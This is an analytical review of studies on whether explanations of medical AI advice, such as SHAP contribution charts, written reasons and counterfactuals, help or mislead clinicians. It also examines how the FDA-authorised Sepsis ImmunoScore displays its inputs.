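*Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports an experiment in which 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with different kinds of explanation for the AI's advice, or none. Written explanations led to over-reliance. Correct explanations misled people into agreeing with the AI when it was wrong, and explanations with many errors worsened their performance when it was right. Explanations helped when they were as correct or incorrect as the advice, but a contribution chart does not guarantee this match.

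*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested input contributions in a diagnostic experiment. Its 121 participants saw advice with one of three kinds of supporting information: the contribution of each input, similar examples, or the system's performance figures. In all three groups, they correctly identified 60% to 62% of the patients with strep throat, compared with 10% when they used a standard clinical prediction rule. The advice itself clearly helped, but showing contributions had no visible advantage over stating how well the system performs.

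### How accurate the software has to be

If explanations make people follow both good and bad advice, their overall value depends on how often the advice is good. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in 257 Chinese medical students. The paper calls the task diagnostic, but the students were choosing one of five drugs for each of 15 patients. They divided 100 percentage points among the drugs by how likely each was to be correct, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time, while the students had scored 61.7% in an earlier test without it.

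About half of the students also saw GPT-4o's written reasons. The reasons raised the average probability that students gave the right drug from 87.4% to 93.7% when the advice was correct, but lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the advice was wrong.

One case shows why reading the reasons was often not enough to judge the advice. A man with a past heart attack had very high triglycerides, a type of blood fat. GPT-4o gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being the right drug and fenofibrate 30%. Its explanation included his blood results and a statement that fenofibrate is particularly effective for severely raised triglycerides. Confirming those results would not necessarily tell a student which drug to choose.

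Let $p$ be the share of the software's advice that is right, $b$ the benefit of explanations when it is right and $h$ the harm when it is wrong. Explanations help on balance if $pb$ is greater than $(1-p)h$, which gives

$$p > \frac{h}{b+h} = \frac{4.9}{6.3+4.9} \approx 0.44$$

The software therefore has to be right more than 44% of the time. Given the sampling error in the two effects, that threshold could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 27% to 60%. Another draft of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports effects of 4.3 and 4.6 points for the same experiment, which would put the threshold at 52%.

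The calculation assumes that $b$ and $h$ would stay the same if the software's accuracy changed, but they might not. People may trust a very accurate system even without explanations, and its few remaining errors may be harder to spot. The calculation also assumes that a point gained is worth as much as a point lost. If each point lost mattered three times as much as each point gained, for example because the losses left dangerous infections untreated, the threshold would rise to 70%.

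Even so, the students scored 61.7% on their own, so software that was right less than 44% of the time would have been a poor adviser with or without explanations. For the group as a whole, explanations were worth having with any software that was worth consulting. The average conceals a large difference between students who were right before they saw the advice and those who were wrong:

| Student's first answer | Gain when the AI was right | Loss when the AI was wrong | Accuracy needed |
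|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.6 points | 14.4 points | 96% |
| Wrong | 13.9 points | 1.3 points | 9% |

A student who already had the right answer could gain almost nothing from the explanation and could lose a lot. The 96% is the AI's accuracy on the questions these students got right, which is probably higher than its overall accuracy because some questions are easy for everyone. It is also a rough figure, since the 0.6-point gain was not significant. But the pattern suggests that explanations could do more harm than good for experienced prescribers, who are more often right to begin with.

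Most of the damage came from the wrong advice itself. Students who started with the right drug gave it a probability of only 35.7% after seeing wrong advice without explanations, and 21.3% after seeing wrong advice with them. A hospital that removed the explanations would therefore still have a large over-reliance problem.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* that misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy among 111 novice medical students, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over no explanation. If the true benefit of correct explanations is close to zero, showing explanations would not be worthwhile at any realistic error rate.

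### Expertise and skin disease

Experience may give some protection against wrong AI advice. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors on photographs of skin. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, either alone or with a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

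Members of the public had to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 8.6 points with the prediction alone and by 13.4 points with the written explanation. Wrong advice lowered it by 14.6 and 21.1 points, respectively. The explanation therefore added 4.8 points of benefit when the AI was right and 6.5 points of harm when it was wrong, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The AI was right for 10 of every 12 images, so the explanation helped on balance here too.

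The doctors had the much harder task of naming the disease from a photograph, with dozens of possible answers. Wrong advice made almost no difference to their accuracy, with or without explanations, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors were resilient to the AI's mistakes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the doctors named the disease correctly only 11.5% of the time without AI and so had very few right answers to lose. Their accuracy also would not change if wrong advice led them from one wrong diagnosis to another.

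Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the written explanation, but the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant. With the written explanation, clinicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it had without AI. This is useful because a doctor who knows that she is unsure is more likely to ask a colleague or order another test.

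### Step-by-step reasons in radiology

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result in favour of explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 as either a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

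Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer. Those who saw the list of five diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than those who worked alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify the AI's errors.

The study's own figures for wrong advice don't support that very well. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, and in 25.0% or 30.6% with the short answer, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. The reasoning didn't make them any better at rejecting bad advice. They did follow correct diagnoses slightly more often with it, and they also received more of them, because GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step, instead of 15. One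 extra correct case can add up to 5 points to a radiologist's score.

When the team compared only cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison leaves out the cases where the formats differed most, so it could miss a real benefit. Step-by-step reasoning still did better than the short answer in a statistical model that adjusted for the AI's correctness. The explanation may well have helped, but probably by leading radiologists to accept good advice.

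More worryingly, radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses followed the AI's first choice in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list can stop doctors from thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

The most common proposal for reducing over-reliance is to make doctors record their own judgement before seeing the software's answer. They would then have something to compare that answer with, instead of letting it shape how they see the patient. Zewe reports that requiring a diagnosis from the user first, and then having the AI suggest other conditions to consider, might be more effective than detailed explanations.

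Xu and colleagues tested whether it matters when people see the AI's suggestion. Half of the participants decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer. The others saw the suggestion first and later reconsidered the case with it hidden. The timing made no significant difference to final accuracy for either the public or the doctors.

The researchers also counted "deferential" participants, who were wrong on every case the AI got wrong. Seeing the AI first raised their share by an average of 8.4 percentage points among the public, which was not significant, and by 19 points among doctors with written explanations. This measure is crude for such a difficult task, because a doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still have roughly a 74% chance of getting all of two or three such cases wrong and being counted as deferential.

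Recording an answer first is not enough to prevent over-reliance. Every student in the Khanna experiment did so, and many who had chosen the right drug still changed their answer. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so recording an answer may still have reduced these losses. It may also make doctors less open to good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards.

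Showing the software's uncertainty is another option. In the Khanna experiment, half of the students saw a single recommended drug, and the others saw probabilities for GPT-4o's top two choices. This table gives the average probability that students assigned to the right drug when GPT-4o's advice was wrong:

| Form of advice | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended drug | 10.4% | 7.3% |
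| Probabilities for two drugs | 18.2% | 11.6% |

When the advice was wrong, students who saw probabilities did better than those who saw one drug, whether or not they were also given reasons. Khanna and colleagues nevertheless say that probabilities backfired, because reasons did more harm when shown with probabilities (6.6 points) than with one drug (3.1 points). The reasons removed much of the advantage of showing uncertainty, which is a good argument for showing probabilities without them. When the advice was correct, students who saw probabilities did 3 to 4 points worse.

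Khanna and colleagues also propose showing explanations only to less competent users. They estimate that this would gain 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 from showing explanations to everyone, but the 4.7 is an average over only the half of students who would still see explanations. Averaged over all students, the gain is about 2.3 points, which is less than from showing explanations to everyone. The policy could still be right for a hospital whose doctors are mostly experienced.

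A second opinion may be a better safeguard than any display. In the simulated ward, doctors wanted senior help in 40% of cases before they saw any advice and in 57% after they saw unsafe advice. Junior doctors asked more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). But colleagues can also make things worse. When the nurse, following a script, urged doctors to accept an unsafe recommendation they had just assessed, two junior doctors who had stopped it changed their minds.

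With antibiotics, it may be easy to show advice only after the doctor has made a choice. The INSPIRE prompts appear only once a doctor has ordered a broad-spectrum antibiotic.

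## What clinicians say about contributions, and whether they read them correctly

Clinicians who see a chart of contributions usually say they like it, and many say they understand it, but neither answer shows that they read it correctly. To check, researchers have to ask them questions with known answers, which is much harder than collecting opinions.

Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, reviewed 31 studies in which people tried out explanations for clinical software. More than 80% of the studies used methods such as SHAP, which explain a model after it has been trained, and they typically included fewer than 25 clinicians. Most relied on questionnaires, interviews and think-aloud sessions, in which participants describe their thinking as they work. Explanations generally raised trust and confidence, but they often took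 more mental effort and fitted poorly with how doctors reason.

Samples this small can easily miss a problem. If all 25 clinicians in a study read a chart correctly, as many as one in nine clinicians elsewhere could still misread it.

### A score of 235 out of 240

The best result for correct reading comes from Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*. They showed 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians the screen of an AI sepsis test for real patients, with and without SHAP values. The clinicians each assessed eight cases and interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of the 240 assessments (98%). In all 240, they said the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm produced its result, and all 30 clinicians preferred the screen with SHAP values.

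Watson and at least three co-authors work for Prenosis, the company that makes the test. The count could still be right, but a company with an interest in the result helped choose the questions, and the score depends heavily on which questions were asked. The abstract doesn't define what counted as a correct interpretation.

How well clinicians score depends on what counts as reading the display correctly. For the invented patient with a 76% risk of resistance, an easy question would be whether the past culture raised or lowered the estimate, which anyone can answer from the direction of the bar. A harder question would be what the estimate would have been without the information about recent antibiotics, because subtracting that contribution gives the wrong answer. A group could score 98% on questions of the first kind and still fail most of the second. The study is therefore good evidence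 that clinicians can read this display as its makers intended, but much weaker evidence that they know which conclusions it supports.

Clinicians reported better understanding in every assessment, including the five in which they misread the contributions. Asking them whether the explanation helped them understand would therefore not have revealed any of these errors.

The unanimous preference is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the alternative was the same screen with less information. Clinicians might have liked any sensible addition just as much. The study's main outcomes were interpretation and self-rated understanding, and it didn't measure whether anyone would have treated a patient differently.

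### Reading a piperacillin dashboard without instructions

Clinicians at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium had more trouble with SHAP. *Towards Trustful Machine Learning for Antimicrobial Therapy* (2025) describes a dashboard for a model that predicts how much piperacillin is in an intensive care patient's blood. Standard doses often miss the target range, and laboratories can't always measure the level quickly enough to correct the dose. Six intensive care doctors and a microbiologist worked through five real cases without guidance on how to use the dashboard.

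The dashboard explained each prediction with a SHAP chart of the model's nine inputs, a set of curves, and a list of earlier patients whose data had influenced the prediction. Each curve showed how the predicted level would change if one input changed and the others stayed the same.

All participants described the curves correctly. Several couldn't fully work out what the SHAP chart was for, and ratings of it varied widely. Participants recognised the earlier patients as similar cases but couldn't tell whether the model had learned from them.

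Seven people are too few for a meaningful percentage, but there is a good reason for the curves to have done better. A doctor adjusting a dose wants to know what would happen if the patient's kidneys cleared the drug faster. In the paper's example, the curve shows that the model would predict 60 mg/L if creatinine clearance (a measure of kidney function) were 150 ml/min. A contribution can't provide that figure because it only compares the patient with an average.

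The colours may also have confused clinicians. The Ghent chart uses green for inputs that raise the predicted level and red for inputs that lower it, while SHAP's own charts use red for inputs that raise the output. A doctor who has learned one scheme could read the other backwards. Green also suggests that a change is good, even when the patient already has too much of the drug and a higher level would be worse.

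Participants rated three parts of the dashboard highest for explaining the model: the predicted level, the last dose and the scale showing the therapeutic range. None of these shows how the model reached its prediction, but they let a doctor judge what the prediction means for the patient, which may matter more on a ward.

Instructions might have removed some of the confusion about SHAP. They are easy to provide in a study, but a hospital would have to repeat them for every new group of junior doctors.

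### What clinicians prefer

When researchers offer clinicians several kinds of explanation, contributions often come first. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a prototype that warns when a patient with heart failure is about to get worse. Each saw three explanations of the same prediction, which used seven measurements. Most preferred SHAP, because they found the graphics intuitive. They considered Anchors too superficial. (Anchors is a method that produces an if-then rule, listing a few conditions that are nearly always enough to give the same prediction.)

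But clinicians can like a bar chart without knowing what the bars measure, especially when longer bars obviously mean "more important". Their preference still helps a designer choose between a chart and a written rule, but it is weak evidence of what clinicians would conclude from either.

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues asked ten Italian clinicians, half of them infectious disease specialists, about a model that predicted whether patients with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed. The inputs included white blood cell count and C-reactive protein. For each patient, the clinicians saw SHAP values, a small decision tree from the AraucanaXAI method, and a Bayesian network, a model that can be read directly as a diagram of linked probabilities. They rated how easy each was to understand and how much it helped them decide. They liked SHAP best because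 it was simple.

The clinicians also agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. "Wrong" here means that the prediction differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, so some clinicians may have had good reason to agree with it. Each clinician also saw the correct predictions first, which may have made them more trusting of the wrong ones. The figure is still worrying, because the clinicians saw three explanations of every case and knew that some predictions were wrong.

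The ratings were not very consistent. Two clinicians rated each case independently, and none of the five pairs reached even moderate agreement about any of the methods, so a rating reflects the person giving it as well as the explanation. With only a few raters, one person can noticeably change the result. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* reports average scores of 3.60 to 4.60 from five clinicians who rated its SHAP explanations. If one of them had given 3 instead of 5 on any item, that item's average would have dropped by 0.4. These scores are not evidence of clinical benefit, as the paper states, and in the drip-rate experiment doctors' ratings didn't predict how closely they followed the advice.

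The largest of these comparisons, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), recorded which inputs clinicians considered important as well as their opinions. Thirty-nine US nurses and physicians reviewed five cases of patients at high risk of dying or needing intensive care, and listed the five inputs they thought best indicated the danger. They then saw a contribution chart, a counterfactual (a change to the patient's data that would have changed the prediction) and an if-then rule, in random order, and could revise their list after each one.

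All three explanations changed some lists and raised trust and self-rated understanding. Contributions had the most significant effects on every measure. Nearly half of the participants wanted several types of explanation together, and they generally preferred short versions.

The comparison was slightly uneven because the contribution charts always showed at least five inputs, while the counterfactuals and rules averaged fewer than four. Participants who had to name five inputs could copy a whole list from the chart, but usually not from the other two explanations. Copying may also have been a mistake, since an input that matters to the model isn't necessarily a good sign of how the patient is doing. An expert had checked that all five patients seemed to be at high risk, so the extra trust was mostly deserved. Brown's team would have needed to include some false alarms to find out whether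 contributions also raise trust in wrong predictions.

Dropout is another reason to be cautious about enthusiasm in studies like this. Of the 62 people who started the survey, which took 48 minutes on average, 23 didn't finish, and they may well have been less interested in explanations than those who did.

### Counterfactuals

Suppose the software recommends a broader antibiotic when the estimated risk of resistance is at least 60%, and the invented patient's risk is 76%. A counterfactual explanation might read, "If the past culture had shown no resistance, the estimated risk would be 33%, and the software would suggest the standard drug." To find this explanation, the software changes the patient's data, reruns the model and looks for a small change that moves the estimate across the threshold.

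Showing the contributions helps a doctor who doubts the culture result. If the report turns out to belong to another patient, she can see immediately that the case for the broader drug no longer holds.

A counterfactual can still be incomplete. The same advice may also depend on the patient's recent antibiotics, so that a different treatment history would bring the estimate below 60% too. If the display has room only for the counterfactual about the culture, a doctor could wrongly assume that the culture is the only fact worth checking.

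The cardiologists and other professionals whom Haas and colleagues interviewed liked counterfactuals because they seemed to suggest what to do, but acting on them can be dangerous. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a patient's risk would have fallen below the alert level with a slower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less oxygen in the air the patient was given. The first three sound like goals of treatment. Less oxygen is on the list because sicker patients need more of it, and a clinician who turned the oxygen down to improve the score could do serious harm.

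Haas's team warns that clinicians need careful limits on using counterfactuals to choose treatment. One sensible limit would be to have the software change only facts a doctor might want to correct or recheck, such as a culture result or a doubtful blood test, and not treatments. The wording should also encourage doctors to check a result ("if this result were wrong, the advice would change") rather than treat a number ("lower this value to reduce the risk").

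### Two explanations of the same alert

Different methods can give different reasons for the same prediction, and clinicians seem to mind this less than researchers do. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. The software in their scenarios predicted, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient would set off the hospital's early warning system.

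In one scenario, two methods each listed three main factors behind the alert. The first method put the vital sign that later triggered the alarm at the top, while the second left it out. In another scenario, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The clinicians said such disagreements were not a major concern as long as the alerts were accurate.

The researchers chose only cases in which the alert was right, so we can't tell from the interviews how clinicians would feel about conflicting explanations when they don't yet know whether an alert is accurate. The listed factors are supposed to help a nurse decide whether to trust the alert. If they leave out the vital sign that is getting worse, she may dismiss a correct alert, and if they make a false alarm look plausible, she may act on it.

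Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and less once clinicians have learned from experience that it works. This seems likely, and would fit the low use of optional explanations in the antibiotic switching experiment. But it is a prediction, because none of the 14 participants had used AI-driven decision support, so none had experienced needing its explanations less over time. Eleven had used other decision support, and three had worked only with paper systems.

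### What doctors look for in sepsis advice

The screen in the KINBIOTICS pilot showed patient data and a suggested antibiotic but no chart of contributions, so the doctors interviewed had to say what they needed to judge the advice. Most of what they mentioned was information about the patient. One hesitated to start such a broad-spectrum antibiotic when procalcitonin was completely normal. Others wanted the model to include the suspected site of infection among its inputs and to suggest combinations of drugs as well as single ones.

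Clinicians agreed with the software less often once culture results were available. Across the five cases, they accepted 56 of 90 first suggestions (62%) but only 41 of 90 suggestions for the next stage (46%). In one case, 11 of 18 accepted the first drug and just one of 19 accepted the later advice. The model may have been worse at the second task, but a culture also gives doctors a definite result to check a drug against, which they usually lack at the first suggestion.

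The doctors told Düvel and her colleagues that time would mainly determine whether they accepted the system, which would have to produce a clear recommendation faster than they could. They also saw the extra work of justifying a departure from the advice as a barrier. A hospital that requires a written reason for every refusal could therefore get more agreement without persuading anyone, and the on-screen explanations would not be the cause.

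Think-aloud sessions can show what happens between seeing advice and accepting it. Sivaraman and colleagues found four groups of clinicians: those who ignored the AI Clinician, those who relied on it, those who negotiated with it, and those who considered each recommendation and then accepted or overrode it as a whole.

A clinician who negotiates with an antibiotic recommendation might agree to treat at once but choose a narrower drug, or give the broad drug tonight and plan to stop it if tomorrow's cultures are negative. A single chart for the whole recommendation doesn't help her much, because she needs to see the inputs that justify starting treatment, such as low blood pressure, separately from those that justify a broad drug, such as a past resistant culture.

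Haas and colleagues report that participants in those sessions found comparisons between alternative treatments especially persuasive. This is another reason to explain the difference between two drugs instead of the score for one. Persuasive comparisons can also be wrong, so a designer should test them with bad advice before using them on a ward.

### What to show beside each input

These studies suggest showing clinicians more than the usual row of bars. The Ghent clinicians found the therapeutic range more helpful than any of the explanations, and the KINBIOTICS doctors struggled when a value they relied on was missing. Brown's charts linked each contribution to a measurement at a particular hour, because the same vital sign can matter at one time and not at another.

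For the invented patient, whose estimate starts from an average of 20% and ends at 76%, the display could look like this:

| Input | This patient | Normal | When | Effect on estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past urine culture | Resistant to the first-choice drug | No resistance | 5 months ago | Raised it by 35 points |
| Recent antibiotics | 7-day course | None | Ended 3 weeks ago | Raised it by 15 points |
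| White blood cell count | 11.5 thousand per microlitre | 4.5 to 11 | Today, 6:10 am | Raised it by 6 points |

Seeing each input's value lets the doctor catch a wrong result or notice a missing one. Seeing its time lets her notice that a culture is old or that a blood test came before the patient deteriorated. She can use either without understanding Shapley values, and either can give her a good reason to reject the advice.

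A normal range gives a blood test the kind of scale that the Ghent clinicians valued, but it is harder to add than it looks, because contributions compare the patient with a reference population, not with a healthy person. In the earlier example, a white count of 11.5 lowered the estimate when the reference population was patients with suspected sepsis, whose average was 14. A display with normal ranges would label that count as high but show it reducing the risk, and many doctors would take this for a fault. A short note can prevent that: "High, but lower than in most patients with suspected sepsis."

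Displays should describe direction in words as well as colours or arrows, because it can mean either whether a value is above or below normal or whether it raised or lowered the estimated risk. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample report that shows abnormal values in red, with an up arrow if the value is above normal and a down arrow if it is below. A low platelet count would get a down arrow even if it raised the patient's estimated risk of sepsis. "Low; raised the risk" is longer than an arrow but much harder to misread. The size of the effect should be in percentage points where possible. Brown's charts used standard deviations from the average contribution, which clinicians could not convert into a change in risk.

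Displaying trends needs more care. A C-reactive protein of 120 is encouraging if it was 250 yesterday and alarming if it was 30, so the earlier result is worth showing. But a model that uses only the latest value gives both patients the same contribution. If the display puts a falling line beside the bar, a doctor may assume the software has already taken the improvement into account. The display should label anything the model didn't use.

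Haas's team recommends layering explanations, with a quick overview first and more detail for those who want it. Since clinicians in the switching experiment rarely opened explanations, the overview has to include whatever a doctor needs for safety. Counterfactuals and what-if curves can be shown only when a doctor clicks for them, because she will mostly want them when she already doubts a particular input.

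Before installing such a display, a hospital could test it on a few dozen of its own clinicians, with questions about more than which direction a bar points. Some questions should be unanswerable from the chart, such as whether stopping a drug would help the patient or how far the estimate would fall if tomorrow's white count were normal. Clinicians who confidently answer these instead of saying "you can't tell from this chart" have misread it, even if they like the display.

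## What systems in use and their regulators show

A product has to work with whatever the hospital record contains, and its users may not get the training or carefully chosen cases that an experiment provides. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis, is a well-documented product that shows clinicians how inputs contributed to its result. In April 2024 it became the first AI tool for sepsis to be authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It doesn't recommend an antibiotic, but the likelihood of sepsis largely determines how quickly a doctor should start one.

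### How the Sepsis ImmunoScore works

A doctor orders the score much like a blood test, for an adult who has suspected sepsis and a blood culture on order. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a page from a regulatory consultancy, reproduces the FDA's summary of its decision, which lists 22 inputs:

- age
- six vital signs: systolic and diastolic blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate, heart rate and blood oxygen
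- four blood counts: white cells, neutrophils, lymphocytes and platelets
- nine chemistry results: urea nitrogen, creatinine, sodium, potassium, chloride, carbon dioxide, albumin, bilirubin and lactate
- C-reactive protein and procalcitonin

Twelve of these inputs are required. If any of the twelve is still missing after three and a half hours, the screen shows "No Result". If any of the other ten are missing, the software estimates them from the available inputs.

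The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of 1,000 decision trees. A fitted curve converts the average into a score from 0 to 100, and fixed thresholds sort patients into four categories: low (below 12.2), medium (up to 30.6), high (up to 87.2) and very high.

The inputs' contributions, added to the average score of the 2,366 patients in the training data, equal the patient's own score. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (2024), specify that the contributions are interventional, so the software fills in hidden inputs without regard to the known ones. It estimates the contributions by random sampling, in 100 rounds with a fixed seed. The seed makes the software draw the same random numbers every time, so repeating the calculation on the same data gives identical contributions and can't reveal the sampling error that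 remains.

Prenosis deliberately left out treatments and other inputs that depend heavily on a clinician's judgement or a hospital's habits. This avoids the main fault of Epic's first sepsis model, whose scores partly reflected the doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis. Suspicion still determines who gets a score, since every patient in the training data had a blood culture order.

### A score of 92

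The FDA's summary includes a sample screen for a patient with a score of 92, in the very high category. It groups the inputs by direction:

| Input | Value | Time of measurement | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 63 per minute | 18:33 | Raised it |
| Systolic blood pressure | 77 mm Hg | 22:47 | Raised it |
| Procalcitonin | 5.47 ng/ml | 22:43 | Raised it |
| Sodium | 150 mmol/L | 15:04 | Raised it |
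| Temperature | 39.92°C | 22:47 | Raised it |
| C-reactive protein | 216.77 mg/L | 22:47 | Raised it |
| Chloride | 117 mmol/L | 15:04 | Raised it |
| Platelets | 423 thousand per microlitre | 11:48 | Lowered it |
| Creatinine | 0.85 mg/dl | 15:04 | Lowered it |
| Age | 56 | – | Lowered it |
| White blood cell count | 11.5 thousand per microlitre | 11:48 | Lowered it |
| Albumin | Unavailable | – | Not shown |

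A doctor would expect most of this. Low blood pressure, a high fever and a high procalcitonin point towards sepsis, and a normal creatinine suggests that the kidneys are working. The white count is surprising because 11.5 is slightly above the normal range, and doctors usually take a high count as a sign of infection.

The reference population could explain it. The software compares this patient with people whose doctors already suspected an infection, 32% of whom had sepsis. If their average white count was above 11.5, this patient's count would be low for the group and could reduce the score, as in the earlier example where a contribution changed sign. This is an inference, since neither the FDA's summary nor the paper gives that average. Age fits the same pattern. Few doctors would consider 56 a protective age in general, but it is below the training patients' average of 64.

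The model may instead have learned that very low counts are the most dangerous, since overwhelming infection can use up white cells. The contribution may also be so small that its direction means little. The FDA's summary totals the size of each input's contributions across the validation patients, and the white count ranks last of the 22 inputs. Dividing the totals by the 698 patients with a score gives an average of about 0.4 points for the white count, compared with 3.8 for procalcitonin. If the result of a single sampling round typically varied by 3 points, the average of 100 rounds would still have an error of about 0.3 points, enough to reverse the direction of many contributions of this size. Prenosis could settle the question by publishing the average white count and a curve showing how the score changes with the count.

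The breathing rate deserves more attention than the white count. A rate of 63 is about four times the normal adult rate, and the reading was over four hours old. According to Bhargava and colleagues, the software uses the highest breathing rate and the lowest blood pressure from the previous six hours, so it may well pick a reading that a nurse mistyped. A doctor who sees 63 at the top of the list can check it by counting the patient's breaths. The value and time are enough to expose such a mistake, but ranking the inputs by contribution helps the doctor notice it.

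The screen correctly shows albumin as unavailable, but the software still used an estimate, and estimated inputs have contributions too. The sample also lists only 12 of the 22 inputs, although MedTech Dive describes the product as ranking all of them. A doctor therefore can't add up the contributions on this screen to get 92.

### Why 92 does not mean 92%

The FDA warns clinicians not to read the score as a probability. In the validation data, 41% of patients who scored between 50 and 67 had sepsis, compared with 42% of those between 67 and 87 and 70% of those above 87.

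Part of the reason is probably the change of hospitals. Prenosis fitted the final curve to training patients, so their average score should be close to their 32% rate of sepsis. At the three hospitals that tested the finished model, the rate was 22%. The method of diagnosis also differed. Software applied the definition of sepsis to the training records, while physicians reviewed the validation patients' charts. A chart of contributions for a patient at one of the new hospitals would therefore start about 10 points above the local rate of sepsis, without showing the difference.

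The categories are more reliable, since the share of patients with sepsis rose steadily from one to the next:

| Category | Patients | Had sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 3.0% |
| Medium | 157 | 12.7% |
| High | 276 | 36.6% |
| Very high | 33 | 69.7% |

The boundary between low and medium matters most for antibiotics, and feature contributions don't explain why Prenosis put it where it did. The company set it so that half of the training patients without sepsis would score above it, to match how often such patients already received antibiotics within three hours of a blood culture. This built a current level of overprescribing into the threshold. At the new hospitals, 59% of patients without sepsis scored above the boundary. The score missed only 7 of the 151 patients with sepsis, which may justify the false positives, but a doctor who wants to prescribe fewer antibiotics could reasonably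 prefer a different boundary.

### What the FDA required

The FDA (2024) classified the product as a moderate-risk medical device and set conditions for it and for later products of the same type. The maker must test it on representative patients who were not in the training data, and report results for relevant subgroups. It must also test the effect of measurement errors and missing inputs, show that users can interpret the results, and monitor performance after release. The order doesn't require the product to show how much each input contributed to the score, so a competitor could leave this out if it gave users enough other information to interpret the score.

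Prenosis tested how consistent each input's contributions stayed when measurements contained realistic errors, according to Innolitics' copy of the summary. The company made 200 versions of each validation patient's data, with errors such as up to 4 breaths a minute in breathing rate. It scored consistency on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, with a target of above 0.90 for the ten most influential inputs and above 0.75 for the rest. Every input met its target except temperature, which stayed above 0.50.

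This tests stability more realistically than adding arbitrary noise to every field. The summary concludes that the contributions are "adequately reproducible and correct", but the test supports only reproducibility, because a method that gave the same wrong contributions every time would pass. A deletion test could have provided some evidence of correctness, but the summary doesn't describe one.

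To test the effect of missing data, Prenosis took 305 patients with complete data and replaced all ten optional inputs with estimates. The category changed for 83 patients and went down for 76 of them. The share of "low" patients who had sepsis rose from 2.6% to 7.2%. According to the summary, the product still met its main target, which was that the confidence intervals for the medium and very high categories must not overlap. But the intervals printed there do overlap, at 24% to 47% and 26% to 88%. The test was an extreme case, since no patient in the study was missing more than seven inputs. Still, a doctor who sees several unavailable inputs on the screen has good reason to distrust a low score.

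The FDA listed over-reliance and misinterpretation of the results among the product's risks. It addressed them through user testing, labelling and requirements for on-screen explanations. In the user test, 30 clinicians looked at an image of the screen during a video call at least a day after training. They could consult the manual, and all of them scored above the 90% pass mark. The tasks included finding the time of a measurement, interpreting the score and understanding the contributions. None of the listed tasks required clinicians to recognise and reject a wrong score, so the test provides little evidence about over-reliance.

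The FDA also took a mixed position on what the contributions are for. According to the summary, they explain only how the software calculated the score, not how much importance a clinician should place on an input. Yet clinicians in the user test were also asked whether they found the contributions useful for assessing the patient's sepsis risk. The warning is correct, but a row of red and green bars under headings about sepsis risk encourages clinicians to read the contributions as a guide to each input's importance.

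The company must keep checking the product in hospitals, at first every year or whenever data from 750 orders is available. If the incoming data changes too much, the company must notify users and disable clinical use. These requirements protect patients from a failing model much more directly than a list of inputs could.

### Whether deployed systems improve care

Bhargava and colleagues did not study whether the ImmunoScore changed treatment. Studies of two other sepsis systems examined patients' outcomes, and both systems show clinicians some of the main inputs behind an alert.

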